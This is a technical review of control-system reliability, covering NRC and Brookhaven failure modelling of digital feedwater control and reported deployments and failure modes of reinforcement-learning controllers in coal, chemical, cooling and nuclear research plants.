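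The analysts assumed that staff could not repair the system while the plant was running, so failures could only accumulate. This makes the equations solvable by hand. For a single failure i that causes a loss of automatic control, the probability that it happens before any other failure and within time T is

Pᵢ = (λᵢ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−ΛT))

where λᵢ is the rate of that failure and Λ is the total rate of all failures in the model. The first factor is the chance that failure i comes first, and the second is the chance that something fails by time T. Longer sequences have similar but longer formulas.

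| Failures in sequence | Sequences tried | Sequences that lose automatic control | Probability in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 421 | 112 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 128,779 | 39,497 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 36,844,679 | 11,972,960 | 0.0052 |

The total is about 0.079. Sequences of four or more failures could add at most 0.02. The NRC converts the yearly probability to a frequency with

f = −ln(R) / T

where R is the probability of keeping automatic control for the whole period T. Before rounding, this gives 0.083 losses a year, or one in about 12 years. That is close to the one failure in ten years that ONR normally accepts as the best claim for control instrumentation. A plant with two such systems would have a loss about every six years.

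Single failures account for nearly two thirds of the total, despite the duplicated computers. Many of them are in the valve and pump controllers, which have no duplicates.

The model also gives a 52% chance that at least one component fails during the year. Only about 15% of those cases end in a loss of automatic control within the year. In the rest, the system keeps working, but often with less protection against the next failure.

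### Comparison with operating experience

The plant had used its digital feedwater system since the early 1990s, and the NRC describes two reported failures. In one, maintenance work cut the power to both computers and a valve component failed independently. The water level fell and the reactor tripped automatically. In the other, the valve controller's output slowly increased, the level rose, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand. The likely cause was electromagnetic interference through poorly shielded cables.

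The NRC counts one complete loss of feedwater control from modelled causes in 30 reactor-years and considers this "not inconsistent" with the estimate, but the agreement is loose. At 0.083 a year, one system would lose automatic control about 2.5 times in 30 years, and a reactor's two systems would together lose it about five times. The model may overestimate the failure rate, or operators may have recovered from some losses by hand without a reportable event.

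The estimate is uncertain enough to allow for either. Brookhaven repeated the calculation 1,000 times with failure rates drawn from their ranges of uncertainty. The median was 0.033 losses a year, which would mean about two losses in 30 years for a pair of systems. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.012 to 0.26 losses a year, or from one loss every 83 years to one every four years.

### How much each safeguard helps

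Brookhaven also removed safeguards from the model and recalculated the frequency:

| Safeguard removed | Losses of automatic control per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.083 |
| Check on the valve controller's output | 0.083 |
| External watchdogs | 0.092 |
| Backup computer | 0.16 |
| All validity and deviation checks | 0.37 |

The watchdogs make little difference because few of the modelled failures stop the heartbeat. Even this small benefit may be overstated, because Brookhaven had no design information on the watchdogs and so did not model the possibility of their missing a failure or raising a false alarm.

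The signal checks matter most because sensors and their transmitters fail far more often than processors. The study's failure rate for a level transmitter is about 90 times its rate for a microprocessor. But the figure of 0.37 probably exaggerates the benefit of any one check. The analysts removed the range, rate-of-change and deviation checks together, along with the checks on the valve and pump controllers' outputs. They then treated any out-of-range reading of level or flow as a loss of automatic control. If the software could still compare paired readings, automatic control would survive some of those faults.

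### Adding the behaviour of the plant

Brookhaven's simulation contained the control software but no steam generator, so the sensor readings did not respond to the valve. Another NRC project modelled both the software and the steam generator. Its report NUREG/CR-6942 defined the benchmark feedwater system and showed why the timing of failures matters. A later report, *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling*, applied two methods to the full system. One method can work backwards from an unwanted water level to its possible causes, and the other follows the plant forwards from a fault.

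This project counted the control system as having failed if the water level went more than 30 inches above or 24 inches below the setpoint. The system normally keeps the level within 2 inches of the setpoint. The researchers simulated a day in which reactor power rises from 70% to 78%, holds steady and returns to 70%.

They found that if the valve sticks or its controller's output freezes while power is rising, the steam generator usually ends up with too little water. But it can end up with too much if the level is 1% below normal when the power change begins. Judging a fallback that holds the last valve position therefore requires knowing what the plant was doing when the fallback took over.

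Brookhaven compared its results with this work and found a similar probability of failure, about one in 10,000 over eight hours. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the two projects defined failure differently and appear to have used different failure rates.

### Why the numbers cannot support decisions

The NRC warns that the failure data are not suitable for regulatory decisions or design changes. Brookhaven took many of its rates from a public database that pools failures from different manufacturers and operating environments. The high and low estimates for one component, a digital buffer, differ by a factor of more than 7,000. The analysts also had no data on failures that disable several identical digital parts at once, so they used a general figure of 5% of the individual failure rate. They considered the data so weak that they did not publish a list of the most likely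 failure sequences.

The estimate barely accounts for software errors. Brookhaven had no accepted way to calculate their frequency, so it used an arbitrary rate of one failure in 100 million hours, or about one in 11,000 years. The project that modelled the steam generator also left out software design errors.

More recent experience suggests that this is a serious omission. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed the event reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 events involving digital systems, 20 of them related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of all such trips in the period, and digital feedwater control was among the systems most often involved.

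These reports do not provide the failure rates that Brookhaven lacked, because the records do not consistently show how many devices were in service and for how long. Liu and colleagues examined a broader industry database and found that the cause was unknown for 88.5% of the hardware-related failures and 61.2% of the software-related ones.

Brookhaven's figure of 0.083 is therefore a poor benchmark for a learned controller. The study's account of which failures the safeguards catch and miss is more useful.

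### A computer that is running, in range and wrong

In one failure mode on Brookhaven's list, a microprocessor seems to run normally but sends the wrong output. The study attributes 60% of microprocessor failures to this mode and the other 40% to processors that stop updating their output. The watchdog can catch a processor that stops, but not one that keeps sending a heartbeat along with a bad command.

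Suppose the steam generator needs the valve at 60%, but the main computer calculates 50%. The sensors are working, so their readings pass every check. The valve controller accepts 50% because it is a normal command. It sends 50% back to the main computer, which finds that this matches its own calculation.

The valve controller also compares the commands from the two computers and raises an alarm if they differ for too long. But the backup is in tracking mode, so its command is also 50%. Tracking makes the changeover smooth, but it also removes the independent calculation that could have exposed the error. The water level falls until an operator intervenes or the protection system trips the reactor.

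In Brookhaven's data, a given microprocessor fails this way about once in 5,700 years. A learned controller could fail this way much more often, because a neural network can calculate a bad command even when its hardware works correctly. Detecting a bad command requires a monitor that checks whether commands suit the state of the plant.

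## Where learned controllers are used and how much authority they have

Only operating experience can show how often a learned controller sends bad commands in a real plant, and there is little of it. As of the end of 2026, the published cases range from a system that advises operators at coal plants to one that moves two valves at a chemical plant by itself. US nuclear plants use AI mainly to search and draft documents. The most authority a learned controller has had on a real reactor is adjusting an auxiliary control rod at a university.

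### Advice to operators at coal plants

A coal-fired boiler has far more settings to adjust than a feedwater loop. Powdered coal and air enter the burner at 20 to 48 points, and the air valve at each point affects how completely the coal burns. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a reinforcement learning system that recommends settings for these valves, the coal mills and the steam side. They installed it at four power stations in China.

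No plant owner would let a controller learn by trial and error on a working boiler, so the developers trained it entirely from one to two years of plant records. They first trained a neural network to predict how the boiler responds to a change, then used this simulator together with the real records to train the controller. The reward was

r = 0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in nitrogen oxides

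Breaches of constraints on load, pressure and temperature earned separate penalties. Training then looked for the controller that would

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total penalty] ≤ l

where E means the expected value and l is a threshold. The threshold applies to a weighted mixture of all the penalties, averaged over many situations. A controller can therefore satisfy it and still cross a pressure limit now and then.

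The simulator is least reliable in conditions that the records seldom contain. The developers tested each simulated step by adding small random changes to its inputs, and discarded the step if the prediction varied too much. They also reduced the reward for steps unlike anything in the records:

reduced reward = r / (1 + κ · (p₀ − p))

Here p measures how common such a situation is in the records, the reduction applies when p is below p₀, and κ sets how severe the reduction is. This steers training towards commands that operators have used before, which makes the controller safer but limits how far it can improve on those commands.

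DeepThermal has no direct authority over the boiler. A screen in the control room shows each current setting with the recommended one below it, and colours mark the largest differences. The operators decide what to change, and if the system fails, they continue without it.

The developers reported six tests at two of the stations, most lasting an hour or so and the longest about two hours. Combustion efficiency rose by between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. In the best test it went from 93.34% to 93.99%, which for the same heat means burning

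1 − 93.34/93.99 ≈ 0.7%

less coal. That is worth having at a plant that burns coal all year. The temperature of the exhaust gas also fell by more than 8°C in that test, as one would expect if less heat was going up the chimney.

The comparison is weak, though, because each figure is the largest rise over the starting value during the test, and the developers did not run a similar boiler without the advice at the same time. An operator who watches the combustion closely for an hour might improve it even without the advice. The tests also cannot show how the network would perform if it controlled the valves directly, because an operator can ignore a strange recommendation.

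The tests with reported dates took place in July 2020. The developers planned to retrain the system every few months as equipment wore and conditions changed. Learned controllers next gained more authority in the chemical industry, where they had direct control for weeks at a time.

### Direct control of a distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has a distillation column in Yokkaichi that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column must stay steady to keep the product pure. The plant heats the column with waste heat and uses steam for the rest, and changes in the weather upset the balance. Neither the plant's ordinary control system nor its more advanced optimising software could control two of the valves, so operators moved them by hand.

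The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the controller gained authority in stages:

1. The controller trained on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked its behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge. Operators typed its recommended valve positions into the control system by hand.
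3. The controller moved the two valves itself.

The third stage began with a 35-day run in January and February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller returned to service for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it, and called this the first adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The company has since described the controller as a routine part of operations.

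The two companies reported stable levels, no problems during the trial, and 40% less steam than under manual control. The saving is large partly because the operators had to manage two valves along with their other work. It is weak evidence of what the same algorithm would save in a loop that a PID controller already handles well.

Yokogawa's two accounts differ on one technical point. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa called the controller robust because the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. The later account says that a new version with better stability began operating in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers chose to improve it. In that case, the year of operation is mainly evidence about the second version.

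ENEOS staff described the fallback as stopping the AI and returning the control system to normal operation. They also said that the plant has separate safety instrumentation. But operators had controlled these two valves manually before the AI, because the plant had failed to automate them, so the fallback is for an operator to take over. That works as long as an operator is free and still knows how to control the valves by hand.

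During the first 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it. Having to ask permission delays disconnecting a controller, and in a fast process that delay could matter.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa's next large project, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, involved more than two valves. Several learned controllers manage the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs the acid gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the liquid. Circulating too much liquid wastes steam and power, but too little leaves acid gas in the product.

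The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, ending with autonomous control of the unit's core process, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. As at ENEOS, the controllers trained on a simulator first. Yokogawa then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that they could use its safety functions.

Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, with fewer manual interventions by operators. The companies were then still evaluating the project in detail. These savings are much smaller than the 40% at ENEOS, and are probably a better guide to what an owner could expect at a plant with established automatic control.

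### Cooling data centres and buildings

One of the best-known early examples is a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed to control cooling in Google's data centres. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the effect of possible cooling actions, and the system picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety constraints.

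The review calls this reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed without a public primary source, because the system may instead use predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results and an optimiser chooses among them. The label makes little difference to a plant owner, because in both cases an error in what the networks have learned can lead to a bad command.

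DeepMind and Google later worked with the equipment maker Trane Technologies on two commercial cooling systems, one at a university and one at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller trained offline, and it had several layers between it and the equipment:

- It considered only actions that met the constraints.
- It chose setpoints, while the existing controllers kept running the equipment.
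- If it could find no safe action, it returned control to the building's existing written rules.

This fallback is more complete than the one at ENEOS because the old automatic system is still in place and can do the whole job. But the last step depends on the controller detecting that it has no safe action. If a sensor wrongly indicates that conditions are normal, the controller will stay in charge.

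*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Live A/B tests compared the learned controller with Trane's existing one on the same equipment, which makes the results more convincing than before-and-after comparisons. Four years later, the economics survey still described the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

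Cooling also leaves more time to correct errors than feedwater control does. In the feedwater example where the level drops by 0.1 points a second, the reactor trips after 230 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes could fail to act before the trip. It could choose the level setpoint for a PID controller, but it could not replace the PID controller.

### What US nuclear plants use AI for

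IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had accepted. The products mostly deal with paperwork, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary of the article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Plants produce huge numbers of documents to show that they comply with regulations and to record how they dealt with problems. One supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners for its software, which searches such records and helps prepare submissions.

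The product available to the whole fleet is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with three industry organisations and launched it in August after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask it questions in plain language and search reports of past events at other plants. It cites the source records. A tool to guide staff through troubleshooting was still in development at launch.

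Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as helping plant operators make better-informed decisions. A wrong answer could therefore affect the plant only if someone believed it and acted on it. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not expect AI to make decisions about plant operations in the short or long term.

Some plants also use AI to forecast physical conditions. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*, the plant owners Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software that predicts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. The software does not operate any equipment.

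In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, compared the nuclear industry's use of AI to a car's collision warning. He said AI only alerted operators for now, but might eventually act directly, like the brakes.

In Fierce Network's *AI + Nuclear*, published before NIVA's launch, an NRC spokesman said the agency had received no applications to use AI for safety-related purposes. He said it knew of work on using AI to draft applications, search documents and analyse plant risks. His answer does not rule out learned control in a non-safety-related system, but no US power reactor operator has publicly reported using it.

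### Trials on Purdue's research reactor

PUR-1 is a small research reactor at Purdue University. It opened in 1962, and Purdue replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. It is the only reactor the NRC has licensed with fully digital instrumentation and control, which makes it convenient for testing new control software.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a trial with Purdue and the University of Illinois. The researchers linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. They first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, using an automatic control loop that moved an auxiliary control rod. They then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

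The system kept the power steady by correcting small fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override it throughout. The announcement includes no figures for the length of the trial, the size of the adjustments, or the learned model's performance relative to the ordinary loop that preceded it. The team demonstrated that a remote learned controller can operate a real reactor within tight bounds.

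The reactor is also very different from a power plant. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* compares its output to the power used by ten microwave ovens. At about 1 kilowatt each, that is 10 kilowatts. A large commercial reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 300,000 times as much. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a core with three control rods, cooled by naturally circulating water. The reactor has no turbine or feedwater to control, so the trial could not test how a learned controller handles shrink and swell.

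Purdue has a related project in which the learned parts have less freedom. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a design that works in four steps:

1. Learned models identify what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and look for abnormal sensor readings.
2. Written rules limit which control actions are available.
3. A neural network predicts what each remaining action would do.
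4. A scoring system rules out any action predicted to exceed a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest.

The rules in the second step apply whatever the neural network predicts. The check in the fourth step is weaker because it depends on that prediction being right. Chatzidakis's team tested the design on changes in power demand and on false sensor readings. They noted that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such models perform.

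### PROMETHEUS and controllers that exist only in simulation

In January 2026, INL's director, John Wagner, told Congress about PROMETHEUS, a planned reactor that would be "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", the trade magazine POWER reported. INL intends to check its computer models against data from two of its own small reactors. One of them, MARVEL, is designed to generate 85 kilowatts of electricity, and INL expected to connect it to a local grid in late 2027 or early 2028.

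By July the project had 32 partners, and the US Department of Energy had selected it for $60 million over three years. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) adds that the parties still had to negotiate before any money was paid. The partners now described their aim more cautiously, as designing, building and operating reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". That could mean anything from an operator approving each command to an operator supervising and seldom intervening. PROMETHEUS is still a plan and has not yet produced any operating experience.

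Most other work on learned reactor control is done in simulation. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to supervise a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt, taking the condition of its equipment into account.

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write control rod commands. Given a desired change in power, the model proposes a rod movement, and a reactor simulator calculates the result. The final power was within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% of runs when it was trained on 100,000.

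That is a large improvement, but about one run in 12 still fell outside the 1% band. The larger training set eliminated errors above 10% in the scenarios tested. Each scenario was a single manoeuvre under normal conditions with healthy sensors. Lee and colleagues present the model as one component of a system with separate monitoring and protection.

### The case for learned control

Supporters of learned control in nuclear plants most often point to load following, or changing a plant's output to match demand. Grids with a lot of wind and solar need other plants to do this more often. A reactor that changes power several times a day spends less time in the steady conditions for which engineers tuned its controllers. Lee and colleagues cite several simulation studies in which reinforcement learning controllers followed power changes more closely than a PID controller with fixed gains.

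A learned controller can win that comparison fairly easily. Engineers can change a PID controller's gains with power level, and three-element feedwater control already allows for shrink and swell. A fairer test would compare the learned controller with the best conventional scheme a plant could install for the same effort.

The number of interacting variables is a better argument for learned controllers, at least in coal and process plants. Zhan and colleagues report 70 to 100 main control variables in coal combustion, and most earlier methods optimise only a few of them at a time. Model predictive control is common in refineries and chemical plants but can require too much calculation for very large systems. A learned controller does most of its calculation during training. At ENEOS, the existing automatic controls had been unable to handle even two interacting valves.

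Handling these interactions better improves efficiency, which matters most where fuel, steam or electricity is a large share of the cost. A nuclear plant that runs steadily at full power has less to gain. For small reactors in remote places, the attraction is lower staffing needs. Purdue's researchers envisage staff monitoring several reactors from one distant control room, which would need more automation than today's plants have.

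### The sceptics' reply

Bob Johnson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fierce Network that engineers had worked out how to control nuclear plants long before AI, and that "you don't need AI to run a power plant." He considers reactors relatively simple to operate and thinks AI is more useful for finding patterns in large amounts of data.

Conventional controllers have run nuclear plants for decades, though not always well, as the history of feedwater outages shows. A learned controller would not necessarily prevent those outages, even with a better control law, because most of the failures in Brookhaven's model began in hardware that would still be in place. The learned controller would also add a new way for the system to fail.

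The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for a feedwater loop at a plant that seldom changes power, where the possible gain is small compared with the loss from an extra trip. It is much weaker for a process like the ENEOS column, which conventional control had failed to automate.

### Who reports the results

Most of the evidence comes from organisations that developed or sold the controller, or from their customers:

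| System | Authority | What takes over | Reported live use | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal, coal boilers | Advises operators | Operators continue without it | Tests of one to two hours | Efficiency up 0.31 to 0.65 points from the start of each test | Developers |
| ENEOS distillation column | Moves two valves | Operators, by hand | 35 days, then most of a year, then routine use | 40% less steam than manual control | Vendor and customer |
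| Fadhili gas plant | Controls the core of one unit | Existing control system provides safety functions | In use, with evaluation continuing in late 2025 | 10% to 15% less amine and steam | Vendor and customer |
| Commercial cooling | Chooses setpoints | Existing automatic rules | Two live experiments | 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controller | Developers |
| PUR-1 | Moves an auxiliary control rod | Reactor safety systems can overrule it | One demonstration | Steady power | Research partners |

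Companies have little reason to publicise trials they abandoned, so the successes on record may not be typical. The reports also focus mostly on savings, and none gives figures for how often the controller sent a bad command or how often operators disconnected it. An owner would need both figures to estimate extra trips.

A clean record is also less reassuring than it sounds. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is

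P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

This probability is still 5% when λ is about 3/T. One year without a failure is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as three failures a year. To support ONR's benchmark of one failure in ten years, a controller would need to run for about 30 years without a failure. Several identical controllers could build up that experience sooner, but only if their plants and operating conditions were similar and nobody retrained them during that time.

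## How learned controllers fail

Evidence on how learned controllers fail comes mainly from experiments, most of them in simulators, because there are no fault counts from working plants. The table lists the main failures that training adds to the hardware faults any controller can have.

"Ordinary checks" are those in the feedwater system that Brookhaven studied: a watchdog on each computer, range and rate-of-change checks on the sensors, and comparison of paired readings. The speeds are rough estimates for a feedwater loop. The last column shows whether researchers have observed each failure or only argued that it is possible.

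| Failure | How fast it develops | Would ordinary checks notice? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | Seconds to minutes after conditions change | Only if a reading is also out of range | Observed on real equipment, where the simulator and the plant differed |
| Plausible but wrong command | Seconds to minutes | No | Observed in simulation |
| Oscillation from noise | Seconds, with wear over weeks | Seldom | Observed in simulation and reported on physical systems |
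| Slow bias | Minutes to months | No | Observed in simulation |
| Badly specified reward | Present from the first day | No | Observed in simulation |
| Sensor fault or manipulated data | Seconds to months | Large faults yes, slow drift and small manipulations often not | Observed in simulation |
| Late command | Seconds | Only if the computer stops | Argued, with indirect support from a real experiment |
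| Conflict with another control loop | Seconds to minutes | No | Argued |
| Changed behaviour after retraining | When the plant next reaches an affected condition | No | Observed in simulation |

The level alarms and trips still respond to most of these failures eventually.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

A neural network produces a command for any combination of inputs, including ones that never occurred in training. Suppose a plant loses one of its two feed pumps, and the water level reads 40%, steam flow 95% and feedwater flow 60%. Each reading is in range, so the sensor checks pass, but the training records may contain no example of all three together. The network's command might still be right, but nobody has tested it. If it is wrong, the level moves away from its setpoint within seconds, while the plant is already disturbed.

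Training on plant records can also push the errors in a harmful direction. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain how. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from giving command a in condition s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next condition, a′ is any command available there, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers all commands, including ones that no operator ever gave. Suppose ten untried commands are each really worth 100, and the network's estimates of them are scattered between 90 and 110. The maximum will be near 110, and training passes that error back to the commands that lead there. A controller that learns by trial and error would soon discover the mistake.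 One that learns only from records cannot, and it comes to favour commands whose value nobody has ever observed.

Newer methods avoid this by staying close to the recorded commands, as DeepThermal's reduced reward does for coal boilers.

### Errors in the simulator

A controller can safely try unusual commands in a simulator, but it then depends on the simulator being accurate. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, notes that a simulator can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the real equipment changes and the simulator does not. In a feedwater system, a worn valve or fouled tubes would be such a change.

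A test at the Technical University of Darmstadt shows how much performance a learned controller can lose. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses the controller's operation on the heating network of a research factory. The network has two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler, and hot-water storage. Every three minutes, the controller decided which equipment to run and at which of two setpoints, while the existing local controllers still operated the pumps and valves.

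The developers had calibrated their simulator with plant data. Over two days, its electricity total was within 6% of the measured total, and its gas total was within 5%. But several fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that they were compensating for something missing from the model or for measurement errors.

| Measure | Simulation, written rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, written rules | Real plant, learned |
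|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. In the factory, it cost about 4% more than the written rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. Three days of testing are too few to establish a 4% cost difference, especially as the tests began from different conditions, but the evidence for the larger temperature shortfall is stronger.

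The controller remained stable throughout, so an operator would have seen only that the water was cooler than it should be. The factory's fallback restored the written rules if the storage temperature left its limits, but when the target at the top of the tank was 70°C, the lower limit in the middle was 45°C. A shortfall of a few degrees could therefore continue without triggering the fallback.

A wrong model can affect a learned controller less than a conventional one. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned correction added to a conventional controller at a simulated hydroelectric plant. The researchers set the assumed severity of wear up to 30% too high or too low without retraining. Under demanding conditions, an index of wear rose by at most 12.7% with the learned correction, against 19.7% with the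 conventional controller. Tracking error rose by 3.2% and 11.6% respectively. In this test, the learned part only adjusted a working controller, whereas the Darmstadt controller replaced the written rules for choosing equipment and setpoints.

### Plausible but wrong commands

A learned controller can also give a bad command in familiar conditions with healthy sensors, because a network only approximates the behaviour it was trained on and a small error at the wrong moment can be enough. Every check can still pass, as in the earlier example of the 50% valve command. Adelard says of AI in general that a wrong but highly plausible output may produce no observable symptom.

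The clearest measurements come from *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), a study by the reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay. The researchers trained neural networks to control a simulated pressurised water reactor during load following, with demand low at night and high in the mornings and evenings.

Changing the power also changes where in the core the reactor produces it. Engineers measure this with the axial offset:

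axial offset = (power in upper half − power in lower half) / total power

The controller had to keep the axial offset within 5 percentage points of a reference value at all times, because a large offset concentrates heat in one part of the fuel. It did so by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, or by diluting the boron already in the coolant. The task is difficult because xenon, another neutron absorber, builds up and decays over hours, so the effects of a power change continue long after the change ends.

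### The expert controller and its imitators

The networks learned by imitating an expert controller, a conventional optimiser that uses a model of the reactor. The optimiser simulates the next 30 minutes in one-minute steps and chooses three flow rates, each lasting ten minutes, that

minimise Σ (axial offset − reference)²

subject to |axial offset − reference| ≤ 5% at every step

It then repeats the calculation as conditions change. The method is called nonlinear model predictive control.

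The researchers collected about 80,000 examples of the expert's decisions from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each. They added 100 more runs for each network with a technique called DAgger. In DAgger, the network controls the plant while the expert supplies the command it would have given, so the training data also include situations that the network's errors create.

The study compared four neural networks. Two had an ordinary design, one with layers of 64 neurons and the other with 128. The other two processed slow quantities such as xenon, fast quantities such as power, and the known future demand in separate parts before combining them. One of these was also trained with a penalty that discouraged overlap between the signals inside each part.

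Each network controlled 1,000 new runs of 48 hours, first by itself and then as an aid to the expert:

| Network | Difference from the expert's commands | Cost relative to the expert | Runs within constraints, network alone | Runs within constraints, network starting the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 neurons | 0.80% | 1.12 | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary, 128 neurons | 0.98% | 1.15 | 92.2% | 99.6% |
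| Separated | 0.78% | 1.08 | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Separated, with penalty | 0.68% | 1.07 | 95.3% | 100.0% |

The expert kept every run within the constraints. All four networks came within 1% of the expert's commands on average, yet the best of them broke a constraint in 22 of 1,000 runs. A reactor that followed load all year would go through about 180 such 48-hour periods. At that rate, it would break a constraint about four times a year if real demand resembled the test.

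### Why low imitation error was misleading

The network that imitated the expert most closely broke the constraint in 47 runs, more than twice as many as a slightly less accurate one. An average error mostly reflects the long periods in which the plant is easy to control, whereas a single bad minute can break a constraint. If a network's commands are 20% off for 30 minutes and perfect for the rest of a 48-hour run, a simple average gives an error of

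20% × 30 / 2,880 ≈ 0.2%

Beja-Battais and colleagues show one such failure. About 15 hours into a run, demand had been rising but suddenly fell. The network let the axial offset drop below −5%, while the expert kept it within bounds. Most violations were small, but the researchers counted every one as a failure because the constraint is meant to hold at all times.

When the same networks supplied only a first guess, which the optimiser then improved and checked, they could make the same errors with little effect. The four remaining failures all involved the largest network, possibly because the optimiser stops after 30 iterations, which may be too few to correct a poor first guess.

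This arrangement gives up most of the speed gained by imitation. The expert took about 348 seconds to control a 48-hour run, which is already about 500 times faster than real time. A network alone took about 20 seconds, nearly all of it for simulating the reactor, and the combination took about 290. Speed is therefore a weak reason to remove the optimiser for this task, although a plant with slower computers or sudden changes in demand would benefit more from a good first guess.

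The paper states two main limits. The test runs came from the same random generator as the training runs, so they did not include out-of-distribution inputs or physical changes to the plant. The study also used a simulator of a single plant. The code and data are confidential, so others cannot repeat the test.

In a simulation of reactor power control, Lee and colleagues found that a model with a large imitation error can still control power well. For one group of test cases, their model's rod positions differed from the recorded ones by an average of 27 steps on a 180-step scale. Yet 97.4% of all runs ended within 5% of the target power, because different rod movements can produce the same result. An overall success rate can also hide a type of command that usually fails. Nearly all the failures came when the model moved two banks of rods at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts.

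### Oscillation from sensor noise

Sensor readings flicker slightly even when the plant is steady. In the earlier PID example, the proportional term turns a flicker of 0.1 points in the level into 0.2 points of valve movement, and an engineer can read that ratio from the formula. A neural network has no single ratio, so it may barely respond to a flicker in one operating condition and move the valve several points in another.

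Training can create this sensitivity. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) explains that training moves each command in the direction that raises its estimated value. If those directions differ sharply between two almost identical conditions, the commands will too. The paper describes jerky commands, which waste energy and wear out equipment, as a persistent obstacle to using learned controllers on physical systems.

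A controller can also oscillate without any noise. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three training algorithms on a simulated industrial process. One, DDPG, produced a controller that switched between extreme commands and never settled. According to the paper, this happened because DDPG overestimated the value of extreme commands, a problem related to the one Durkin and colleagues describe. A controller trained with another algorithm, TD3, moved smoothly to the setpoint on the same task.

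In a feedwater system, the valve would move constantly and the level would ripple around its setpoint. The ripple would begin within seconds, but valve damage would take weeks or months. Range checks would not catch this because each command is within the normal range. A reward that penalises valve movement helps, but *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a possible gap in this approach. A controller may be smooth along the paths the plant usually follows but still react sharply when noise pushes the readings off them.

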